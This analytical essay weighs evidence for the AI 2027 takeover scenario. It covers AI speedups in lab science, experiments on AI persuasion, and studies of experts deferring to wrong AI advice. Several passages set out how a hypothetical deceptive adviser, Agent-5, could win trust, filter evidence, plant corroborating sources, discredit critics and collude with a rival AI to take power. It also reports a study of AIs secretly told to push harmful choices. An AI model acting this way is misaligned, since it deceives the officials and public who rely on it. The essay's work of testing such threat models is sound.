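In biology, thinking alone seems to get an AI less far. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first discovery from a laboratory team it had formed that spring. The company said that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

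About 950 copies of Claude searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 to examine further. One copy noticed a row of short repeated DNA sequences in viruses that infect bacteria. The row was beside the genes for one of these enzymes and an unknown protein, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Anthropic says the search would have taken an expert weeks or months. If that means between two weeks and three months, the AIs were roughly 16 to 100 times faster, though their combined working time was about 20,000 hours.

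Human scientists then did all the laboratory work. Early experiments suggest the system might be programmable, like CRISPR, but nobody knew what it did when Anthropic announced the find. The results came out as a preprint, before peer review. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in a comment that Anthropic released.

Within days, a scientist at the University of Copenhagen disputed that Claude had made the discovery on its own. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team, which had studied the enzymes for four years, had been sharing its research with Claude, and that the new finding matched the team's work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier studies had identified the enzyme,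 and claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise key features of the wider system. Amodei said that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

If Claude drew on the Copenhagen team's findings, the 21-hour figure excludes the four years of human research behind them. If it didn't, it found something much faster than specialists had, though it was still searching DNA sequences that people had already collected. The find supports Amodei's claim that existing data contain overlooked discoveries, but it doesn't show that Claude can reduce the laboratory work needed to learn what a discovery does.

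### Laboratories, drug trials and robots

A project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks comes closer to testing that. In February 2026 they reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory to lower the cost of making a protein without living cells. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in only six rounds, and the cost fell to 40 per cent below the previous best. The AI seems to have saved time mostly by running thousands of tests at once, which works for cheap reactions in tiny wells but would not work for missiles.

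Drug development shows a bigger contrast between design and testing. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis and to design a drug, rentosertib, against it. The company says it had a candidate ready for further testing after about 18 months. More than four years later, in June 2025, *Nature Medicine* published the results of the drug's first trial to look for benefits in patients. The trial gave 71 patients the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Each group had only about 18 people, so the company still needs a larger trial. Even if AI had designed the drug in a day, the project would have been only about a quarter shorter.

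Robots can practise far faster in simulation than in the real world. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube using about 13,000 years of simulated experience and no real practice. The real hand then solved the hardest scrambles only 20 per cent of the time, usually failing because it dropped the cube or had trouble gripping it. In 2025, Nvidia said it had generated 6,500 hours of artificial robot demonstrations in 11 hours, nearly 600 times faster than real time. Adding them to real demonstrations improved its robot model's performance by 40 per cent over real demonstrations alone. Simulated experience helps, but so far an hour of it has been worth much less than an hour with a real object.

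These AIs are far weaker than Agent-5, so their results can't set an upper limit on what it could do. A better AI might choose a few dozen mixtures where GPT-5 needed thousands, or notice in advance where a simulation would fail. But the evidence so far shows that thinking has sped up much more than physical testing. If Amodei's estimate of a tenfold speedup is right, the two and a half years between superintelligence and the attack in AI 2027 would bring about 25 years of biological progress. He is only open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, a rate that would bring 250 to 500 years of progress before the attack. Whether the scenario's AIs could do what they do by 2030 depends a great deal on which rate is closer to the truth.

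### Measuring how many experiments AI can save

Researchers could measure how far AI can replace experiments by giving the same practical problem to several laboratory teams, some with no AI, some with an older AI and some with the newest. The problem might be to make an enzyme survive at a certain temperature or a battery last for a certain number of charges. Every team would have the same equipment and budget. The organisers would record how many rounds of experiments each team needed, how many tests it ran and how many days it spent waiting for physical results. An outside laboratory would confirm each success, and the organisers would publish the failures as well.

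The problems would have to be new, since an AI might otherwise remember a published answer. Some should also lack a good simulation. Counting rounds of experiments separately from individual tests would show whether the AI was choosing better experiments or just running more of them at once.

In the 24-month example, the AI can finish five times faster only if it cuts the experiments from 12 months to about 4.7. A superintelligence might well compress decades of engineering into a year or two if the newest AIs already made cuts that large on unfamiliar problems and each generation needed fewer rounds of experiments than the last. But if several generations improved greatly at mathematics and still needed nine or ten of the original 12 rounds, a century of thought in six months would produce little more new technology than the laboratories had time to test.

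## What experiments show about AI persuading the public

Persuasion is easier to test than a drug or a missile because a test needs only willing people and a few minutes of conversation. Studies published since 2025 have enrolled more than 100,000 participants, so there is more direct evidence about this power than about most others in AI 2027. But the AIs in these studies are far less capable than a superintelligence, and most of the conversations lasted about ten minutes. In the scenario, by contrast, people come to trust an AI companion they talk to for hours a day, and its critics lose credibility.

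### How researchers measure persuasion

Suppose 2,000 people rate their agreement with a statement such as "Britain should build more nuclear power stations" from 0 (none) to 100 (complete). One group, chosen at random, then discusses the statement with an AI that argues for it, while the rest, the control group, chat with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Everyone then rates the statement again. If the average rises from 45 to 60 in the first group and from 45 to 47 in the control group, the conversation had an effect of 13 points. Random assignment makes the groups alike in other respects, and the control group shows how much ratings change when people just answer twice.

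An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13 points, or that 13 people in 100 went from complete disagreement to complete agreement and nobody else moved. The two cases would affect a referendum differently, so some researchers also count how many people cross from opposing a policy to supporting it.

People can also change a rating without consequence, and some may give the answer they think the researchers want. Better studies therefore return to the same people weeks or months later, or observe what they do when their own name or money is involved. Most of the studies below are also preregistered, meaning the researchers published their analysis plan before collecting data, so they couldn't pick the most favorable result afterwards.

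### AI against debate champions and canvassers

AIs have faced their toughest human opponents so far in four experiments supported by AISI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyses 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people from these experiments. The researchers released the results in June and added a long-term follow-up in November. The AIs included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. In the first three experiments, the AIs and human persuaders argued for one of ten positions on British policy, in typed conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

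The human persuaders in the first experiment included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters who had competed at world championship level. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants and could win bonuses of £1,000. The AIs still moved people 6.0 points further than the debaters did. Across the first two experiments, the AIs moved people 13.9 points on average, and no individual human did better.

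For the second experiment, the researchers coached 43 debaters with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They also tested an AI slowed to the debaters' typing speed and limited to messages about as long as theirs.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
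|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI held to human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

The coached debaters therefore tied with the restricted AI, but they still lost to the unrestricted one.

In the third experiment, the AIs' opponents were 19 professional canvassers from a British firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They had a week to prepare, and the researchers paid them £140 an hour. Their conversations moved people by 6.9 points, 5.9 points less than the AIs' conversations did.

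The fourth experiment measured actual donations. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, 2,547 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. A control group of 341 people had a conversation unrelated to the charity. Compared with this group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

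That makes the AI more than three times as effective, compared with nearly three times in the June version of the paper. The multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The gap of 14.7 pence is much more reliable, with a margin of about 3.4 pence either way.

The format of these contests favoured the AI. Canvassing usually happens face to face, but the canvassers here had to type. Human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues turned off pasting to stop people from sending AI-written messages, and they acknowledge that this may have slowed the humans down. In a real campaign, a human canvasser could use the AI's text. The experiments didn't test AI against people who also have AI, which is the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor make.

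### More facts, faster

AIs already have superpersuasion, in the sense of outdoing the best humans, at least in short typed conversations with strangers. Their advantage seems to come from making more fact-checkable claims, not from charm. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 such claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI and about 12 from the restricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AIs and humans.

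Participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the researchers restricted the AI, its scores for making strong arguments and teaching people something fell by about 12 points out of 100. Its scores for being enjoyable and for being understanding fell by only about half as much, and people found it more humanlike. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

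The restriction changed speed and message length together, so it is still unclear why more claims help. Each claim might add a little persuasive effect, or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. Some people may also assume that a long case is a strong one.

If volume is AI's main advantage, people's reading speed limits it. At 294 words a turn, an AI produces nearly 1,800 words in a typical six-turn conversation. Someone who reads 240 words a minute would spend more than seven of the conversation's 14 minutes reading them. The persuasive effect grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the claims by the same factor. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about four points. If the pattern continued, another four points would take about 114 claims and more than 5,000 words,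 which hardly anyone could read in 14 minutes.

Agent-5's ability to think 200 times as fast as a person would not raise this limit. Longer conversations would, but they would also give a human persuader time to bring up more facts. Over months of conversation, an AI's practical advantage would be its ability to talk to everybody at once, because no campaign could afford a full-time human companion for every voter.

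At equal speed and length, the AIs of early 2026 argued about as well as a well-coached debating champion, and this comparison may be more informative about intelligence. Human persuaders within each group typically differed by less than one point. These results support the conclusion of Alexander's bell-curve argument, that human talent is not the ceiling, but his example was charisma, and these AIs won by saying more.

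### Persuasion and accuracy

In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AIs discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They tried eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values and a technique that canvassers use to draw out personal experiences. Telling the AI to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an AI told only to be as persuasive as possible.

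Tailoring the conversation to the listener increased the persuasive effect by only 0.43 points on average. The researchers gave some AIs the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and gave others details such as age, gender and party as well. The small gain is evidence against the common fear that a few personal details are enough to manipulate someone. It doesn't rule out larger gains from intimate knowledge, since an AI that had been someone's confidant for a year would know far more about them.

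Extra training helped more. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. An AI then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. If that holds for later systems, the leading company would struggle to keep persuasive AI to itself, and its critics could use it too.

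The more persuasive AIs tended to be less accurate. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 per cent as more accurate than not. When they told a newer version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points, but that about 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

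However, telling one AI to make up information did not make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of producing so many claims than a cause of its persuasiveness. In the 2026 experiments, how much participants suspected their partner of lying was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. A dishonest AI would thus gain little from false claims in a single conversation, but it would also run little risk of being caught.

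### Voters and quiz takers

People probably hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about most policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion before the 2024 American presidential election (with more than 2,000 participants), the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and a Massachusetts ballot on psychedelic drugs. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with an AI that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is more than political adverts usually achieve, but less than a third of the average effect in the 2026 policy experiments, which used different questions and AIs.

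The AIs became much less persuasive when Lin and colleagues told them not to use factual claims, according to the commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that the AIs' factual claims were less reliable when they supported right-wing positions. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which could have put them on their guard, whereas people in AI 2027 would have no such warning.

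In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested how well persuaders could steer people towards right and wrong answers in a quiz with cash prizes. They recruited 1,242 people and paid the human persuaders for success. Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5 per cent of the time when the partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 59.9 per cent when it was a person. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 45.7 per cent for Claude and 35.4 per cent for people. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2 per cent of the questions right, compared with 55.1 per cent when Claude was misleading them.

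Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Claude talked quiz takers out of prize money more often than paid humans did, though those humans had no special training. Opus 4.6 beat trained canvassers at getting people to donate money, but many people like giving to charity, so donating may not have been against their self-interest. These results make the prediction look doubtful for small sums, but nobody has tested it where people have much to lose.

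Experiments have not always found AIs more persuasive than people. In a follow-up by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek v3 was not clearly more persuasive than human persuaders overall, although it was better at misleading people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier studies disagreed about whether AIs or people were more persuasive, largely because they tested persuasion in different contexts.

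Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points at the start of the quiz to roughly four by the tenth question. The human persuaders did not become less persuasive. Claude's decline came mostly from questions on which it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its advice 60.5 per cent of the time, down from 72.6 per cent. The same experience with a human partner made no significant difference.

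This is a problem for a deceptive companion, since hours of conversation a day give people many chances to notice its lies. But Claude had to argue for a wrong answer about half the time. An AI that was reliably helpful and lied only about a few things its users couldn't check would give them much less reason to suspect it. Agent-5 in AI 2027 behaves roughly this way.

### From changed opinions to votes

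In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AIs ask people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one and 19.7 in the other. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Using facts and evidence was among the best strategies for changing opinions, but it ranked last of eight for collecting signatures.

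The AIs changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but collected extra signatures mainly from people who already did. They were therefore better at mobilising supporters than at turning opponents into activists. A takeover might not need much of either, because the public in AI 2027 mostly has to tolerate what its governments and AIs are doing. It takes less persuasion to stop someone from protesting than to make them a supporter.

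Campaigns also have to get people to listen, whereas participants in the experiments are paid to. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated how much that difference matters. In two experiments with 10,417 participants, Claude chatbots were about as persuasive as videos arguing for the same policies. On one immigration policy, both raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later.

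The team then bought adverts on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. One advert offered a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (less than 1 per cent) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes.

The cost of persuading one voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the chance that this changes their vote. Video adverts cost about 5 cents per view, while a chatbot conversation cost $3.68 when the recruitment advert offered no payment. Chen and colleagues estimate that each persuaded voter would cost $48 to $74 with the chatbot, depending on how people were recruited, and $100 with video adverts. This assumes that the chatbot would work just as well outside the experiment, but that the adverts would keep only 1 per cent of their effect,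 the lowest guess among the 12 experts the team asked. The experts' median guess was 14 per cent, which would reduce the cost for adverts to about $7 per persuaded voter.

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Share of the experimental effect that survives | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advert | $0.05 | 1% | $100 |
| Video advert | $0.05 | 14% | About $7 |
| Chatbot, no payment offered | $3.68 | 100% | $74 |
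| Chatbot, no payment offered | $3.68 | 14% | About $530 |

If both methods lost the same share of their effect, adverts would be more than 70 times cheaper, because they cost so much less to show. The chatbot's apparent advantage therefore depends almost entirely on the untested assumption that the two methods lose different shares. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since the people they paid to chat seemed more open to persuasion than those who came through Meta.

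Field experiments give reason for caution about expecting a large effect. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman analysed 49 field experiments on campaign contact with voters in general elections, and found only minimal effects on people's choices. By the time of a general election, most voters know which party they prefer and hear from both sides, and many ignore political messages. The 2025 chatbots did no better than adverts even when people had to pay attention, so those experiments give no reason to expect the chatbots to have a larger effect in a real campaign. Newer AIs are more persuasive in experiments, but nobody has shown that they can change the result of a general election.

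People would already be using AI 2027's companion for work, advice and company, so it would not have to buy their attention. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the main chatbots had 121 million daily users even in March 2025. The companion could slant its answer when someone asked about an election or a new factory zone. This is the best argument for the scenario against the evidence from campaigns, though most people don't use chatbots mainly for politics, and an assistant that kept raising the subject could annoy them.

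If rival parties have equally persuasive AIs, much of their influence should cancel out, as it does when both buy adverts. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the company supplying the AIs could favour one side by deciding which positions the AIs will argue for. In the race ending, the leading American and Chinese AIs secretly cooperate, so competition between them would give the public little protection.

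### How long the effects last

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues kept 36 to 42 per cent of the original change in opinion. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after more than a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues returned to 2,782 participants from the 2026 study involving experts and asked about the same policies 5 to 10 months after they had discussed them. The AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers gave participants in the charity experiment another £1 after about four and a half months, they could detect no effect on donations from either the AI or the canvassers.

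Most of the change seems to fade quickly, and a small part slowly. If opinions kept only 40 per cent of the remaining change each month, a 13-point effect would fall to almost nothing in ten months, but 1.9 points remained. This comparison is rough because it combines different AIs and studies, and the long follow-up was not preregistered.

The effect that remains after a conversation could matter a great deal if it built up over repeated conversations. Ten conversations that each left 1.9 points would add up to 19 points, enough to move someone from mild opposition to mild support. But later conversations might add nothing, because the person had already heard the best arguments. The quiz shows that repetition can even reduce an AI's influence once people distrust it. Nobody knows which would happen over months with an AI companion, so the evidence on persistence is consistent with both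 AI 2027 and its critics' views.

### How much better a superintelligence could get

Making models larger has brought only slow gains. In the 2025 study, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for basic training added about 1.6 points to the effect. Going from 10.6 points to 20 this way alone would take nearly a million times as much computing power. Better methods can do more. Two versions of GPT-4o of apparently the same size differed by 3.5 points, probably because of how OpenAI had trained them after the basic stage. The experiments haven't found a firm psychological limit on how far people can be persuaded, though some theories of communication imply that such limits exist.

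Sceptics of superpersuasion argue that practising persuasion is expensive. An AI can play millions of games of chess against itself overnight, but it needs real people to find out what persuades them. Their responses are also noisy. If individual ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers would need about 6,300 people for each of two ways of arguing to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point difference between them. Chen and colleagues estimate that a conversation with a paid volunteer costs $2.39, so the comparison would cost about $30,000. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a point would take 100 times as many people and cost about $3 million.

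OpenBrain could easily afford that, and ordinary users would give it far more conversations for free. The sceptics' argument is stronger for slow kinds of persuasion. An AI has to wait to find out whether a person will still trust it after two years, or will stay loyal when a scandal breaks. It could practise on simulated people, but it would also learn the simulation's mistakes.

History provides few repeatable examples of extraordinary persuasion. Some cult leaders have talked followers into giving up their savings, their families and even their lives, but those followers came to them, often over many years, and people tend to forget the would-be prophets who attracted nobody. No one could test whether a famous persuader would succeed again with 1,000 random strangers. The 2026 experiments came closer to such a test, and found that even selected, highly motivated people differed little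 in how persuasive they were. A superintelligence may discover methods that no human has used, but neither history nor these experiments provides an example to extrapolate from.

### Testing an AI that people live with

The experiments make it plausible that a widely used AI could move public opinion by several points on subjects most people have hardly thought about, such as the rules for a special economic zone. They give much weaker evidence that it could keep public support once people saw serious harm or heard a convincing warning. In most of the studies, the AI faced no opposition except the participant's existing beliefs. None tested an AI that also works to make its critics look foolish or dishonest, as the one in AI 2027 does.

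Researchers could study the effect of companionship by giving volunteers a good general assistant for six months, after telling them that it might try to influence them on some subjects. For a random half, the assistant would favour one side of a few minor local issues whenever they came up. If ratings varied as much as before, about 1,600 people in each half would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a lasting effect of two points. The researchers would survey the volunteers every month and again half a year after the assistant had gone. If the effect grew steadily and then lasted, the small effect that remains after a single conversation would be a poor guide to how much a companion could persuade people.

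In the same study, some volunteers could also hear regularly from a human expert or a rival AI that disagreed with the assistant. In one group, the assistant would try to undermine that critic's reputation. If a single credible critic cancelled most of the assistant's influence, the scenario's AI would have to silence nearly all of its critics. If people stopped listening to the critic on their assistant's advice, AI 2027's picture of public opinion would be much more believable.

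A chatbot company could find out how many people would listen without payment by offering political conversations to a random selection of its existing users. Researchers would then compare petition signatures or turnout between users who got the offer, including those who ignored it, and users who did not get it. Campaigners already measure the effects of leaflets and phone calls this way.

Each new generation of models would also be worth testing against coached debaters, with the AI held to human speed and length. The two were level in 2026. If later AIs did clearly better under the same restriction, they would be finding better arguments as well as more of them, and people's reading speed would no longer limit the AIs' advantage.

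## Whether an AI adviser could steer officials

In the persuasion experiments, an AI argued for a position and a stranger decided whether to accept it. In AI 2027, Agent-5 rarely has to win over officials that way, because it becomes the best adviser they have ever had and they act on the information it supplies.

### Influence through useful advice

In AI 2027, officials depend on Agent-5, so it can choose the evidence they see, slant its advice and broker favours. It typically brokers a favour by telling one official that a certain senator wants something and might support the official's plans in return. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare losing Agent-5 to working without a laptop while also being abandoned by a best friend. People who refuse to use it are seen as luddites or dinosaurs.

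An adviser can do much of this without saying anything false. Suppose a minister thinks a new factory zone is as likely to be a good idea as a bad one. Ten equally strong studies exist, five for the zone and five against. Each favourable study should double the odds that the zone is a good idea, and each unfavourable one should halve them. A minister who read all ten would end up at even odds. If the adviser passes on four favourable studies and one unfavourable one, the odds become 2³, or 8 to 1, and the minister is 89 per cent confident. The adviser doesn't have to argue for the zone, as long as the minister believes the selection was fair.

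Trusting such an adviser can be sensible. If an AI is right on 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions, an official is right on 75 per cent, and their mistakes are independent, the AI will be right in about 86 per cent of their disagreements. The AI could mislead the official on one question in 100 and still be well worth following on average. But it would choose which question to lie about, and might choose one as important as who commands the drones.

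### Superhuman persuasion or ordinary deference

Some AI safety writers argue that an AI only slightly more persuasive than the best humans could take over a country. They reason that Lenin and Napoleon gained enormous power by working through other people, so an AI could help several ambitious people and back whoever did best. Sceptics answer that people notice strange events and adapt, whereas a program keeps the same flaw until somebody patches it. They add that so many people compete for power that few easy routes to it stay open for long. The historical examples show that such a rise is possible, but they leave out the many would-be dictators who failed.

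A more careful version of the argument is about government advice. In this scenario, an AI tries to make a politician stop trusting a loyal aide by reporting that the aide is working against the politician. Over the next month, a think-tank report, a remark by the chief of staff and many letters from voters seem to support the claim. The politician counts four sources, including the AI, but the other three all relied on that same AI.

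Critics object that democracies have survived unreliable advisers, since specialists already exaggerate the threats in their own fields and bring political biases to their work. They also say the danger in the example is misleadingly called persuasion, when it is officials deferring to a very competent adviser. Defenders of the argument have largely accepted this. They reply that human advisers have done limited damage because politicians still did most of the important thinking themselves and heard from people who disagreed.

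The critics are right about the name, and the distinction affects which safeguards might work. Reading speed limits how many facts an AI can use in an argument, and the effect of one conversation mostly fades within months. Neither limit protects officials much from an adviser they consult before every decision. Teaching them to resist clever rhetoric wouldn't help much either, but giving them sources of information separate from the adviser might.

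The AI Box games are weak evidence about this kind of influence. They involved few players with little at stake, and the player acting as the AI was trying to persuade a guard to release it, whereas the officials already consult Agent-5 by choice. The games are mixed evidence even about persuasion. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite a blog about games played without Yudkowsky, in which the player acting as the AI won some and lost others.

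### How far experts follow wrong advice

The best evidence on experts comes from medicine, where researchers can plant wrong advice and compare the doctors' answers with the right ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

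| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The design resembles Agent-5's approach of earning trust before abusing it, though the radiologists had only ten examples to base that trust on.

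Evidence that appears to support an AI's advice can make experts less careful. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 doctors answer questions about skin disease, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When doctors had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6 per cent of the time. But they did so in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did.

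The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign which wrong answers looked well supported, so some of the gap may come from harder questions. Still, the AI in this study was not trying to deceive anyone, and an adviser that chose its sources to mislead could probably make more of its wrong answers look well supported.

An AI adviser could mislead officials even if it explains its advice. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with visual explanations. People also defer more when advice is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is worrying for government because officials, unlike a radiologist who can recheck a mammogram, often can't find out for years whether a treaty or an industrial policy was a good idea.

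Experiments with the general public suggest the same. Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and the option of asking an AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people who consulted it became more confident even when it led them to the wrong answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes five further experiments, in which access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost stopped people from admitting ignorance. Paying them for accuracy partly corrected this, which suggests that officials with a lot at stake might be more careful than volunteers.

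Part of this behaviour has nothing to do with AI. Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice did significant harm whichever label it carried. Human advisers can therefore mislead experts too, but no human can advise every senior official at once.

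Doctors don't always follow AI, however. *AI Consilium* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did very well alone. The doctors apparently left a lot of good advice unused. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors whose consultations the chatbot had assisted and those of doctors who worked without it. This is decent evidence that the doctors weren't automatically copying the chatbot. It doesn't show what they would have done with bad advice, since the researchers did not plant any.

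Officials may be harder to mislead than doctors because they are used to advice from people who want something. But they would probably become less suspicious of an adviser that had been right for months, and none of these experiments lasted long enough to measure this effect.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

The closest experiment to the politics AI 2027 describes is a trial of 233 people, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Participants discussed imaginary financial or emotional problems with an AI and rated four possible choices, one good and three harmful. Some of the AIs had secret instructions to promote a harmful choice.

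In the financial problems, people moved to a harmful choice about 60 per cent of the time with a manipulative AI and about a third of the time with an honest one, though the paper gives the second figure as 28 per cent in one place and 36 per cent in another. In the emotional problems, the rates were 42 and 13 per cent. Giving the manipulative AI a list of proven psychological tactics hardly changed how often people chose badly. It may have made the AI easier to catch, since 29 per cent of people with financial problems mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13 per cent when the AI had only the secret aim. Most people still called both kinds of AI helpful.

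This supports the idea that an AI with a hidden aim can do damage without being unusually good at manipulation. But the choices were hypothetical, so mistakes had no consequences, and the participants were not experts and had no colleagues to consult. An official deciding on a real budget would have more reason to ask somebody else.

### Dependence on chatbots, and their use in government

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, found that some users treated the AI as an authority over their money, relationships and daily routines, and asked it to command or punish them. Others had the AI draft personal messages, sent them, and later regretted it. Such cases are rare. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality.

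Some people also become emotionally attached to chatbots. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. In a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people that year, researchers from MIT and OpenAI found that the heaviest daily users of a chatbot tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The trial did not establish whether heavy use caused the loneliness, since lonely people may use chatbots more. Attachment among some users falls far short of nearly every cabinet member spending hours a day with a chatbot.

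Officials have begun to use chatbots for advice as well as drafting. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. A senior American general said he and ChatGPT had become close. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that xAI's Grok would be available alongside Google's AI on the Pentagon's network, and said he wanted the leading models on all its networks, classified and unclassified.

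A British case shows how AI errors can reach a public decision. In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police supported a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv's fans at a football match in Birmingham. Its evidence included an earlier match in Britain that Microsoft's Copilot had invented. Nobody in the chain of officials caught the error in time. The chief constable left his job in January 2026, more than two months after the Birmingham match. Outsiders were able to find the error because anyone can look up whether a football match took place. An AI trying to deceive the police would have invented something harder to check, such as a tip from an informer.

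### Why lobbying usually fails

Even excellent political work may not bring quick results. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 randomly chosen policy issues in Washington over four years. The side with more money and staff was only slightly more likely to get its way, and on most issues policy had not changed by the end. Rich and poor groups often work on the same side, which evens out the resources between sides. Existing policy also reflects the strength of the groups that fought over it earlier, so a rich group may have little left to win.

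At first, Agent-5 has the advantage of defending existing policy. In November 2027 OpenBrain is already using its AIs, and Agent-5 only has to keep the committee from ending that use. By 2028 it needs governments to create special economic zones and let it run much of the armed forces. Lobbyists usually fail to get changes that large. In AI 2027, fear of China removes much of the resistance, as wars and crises sometimes do in real politics.

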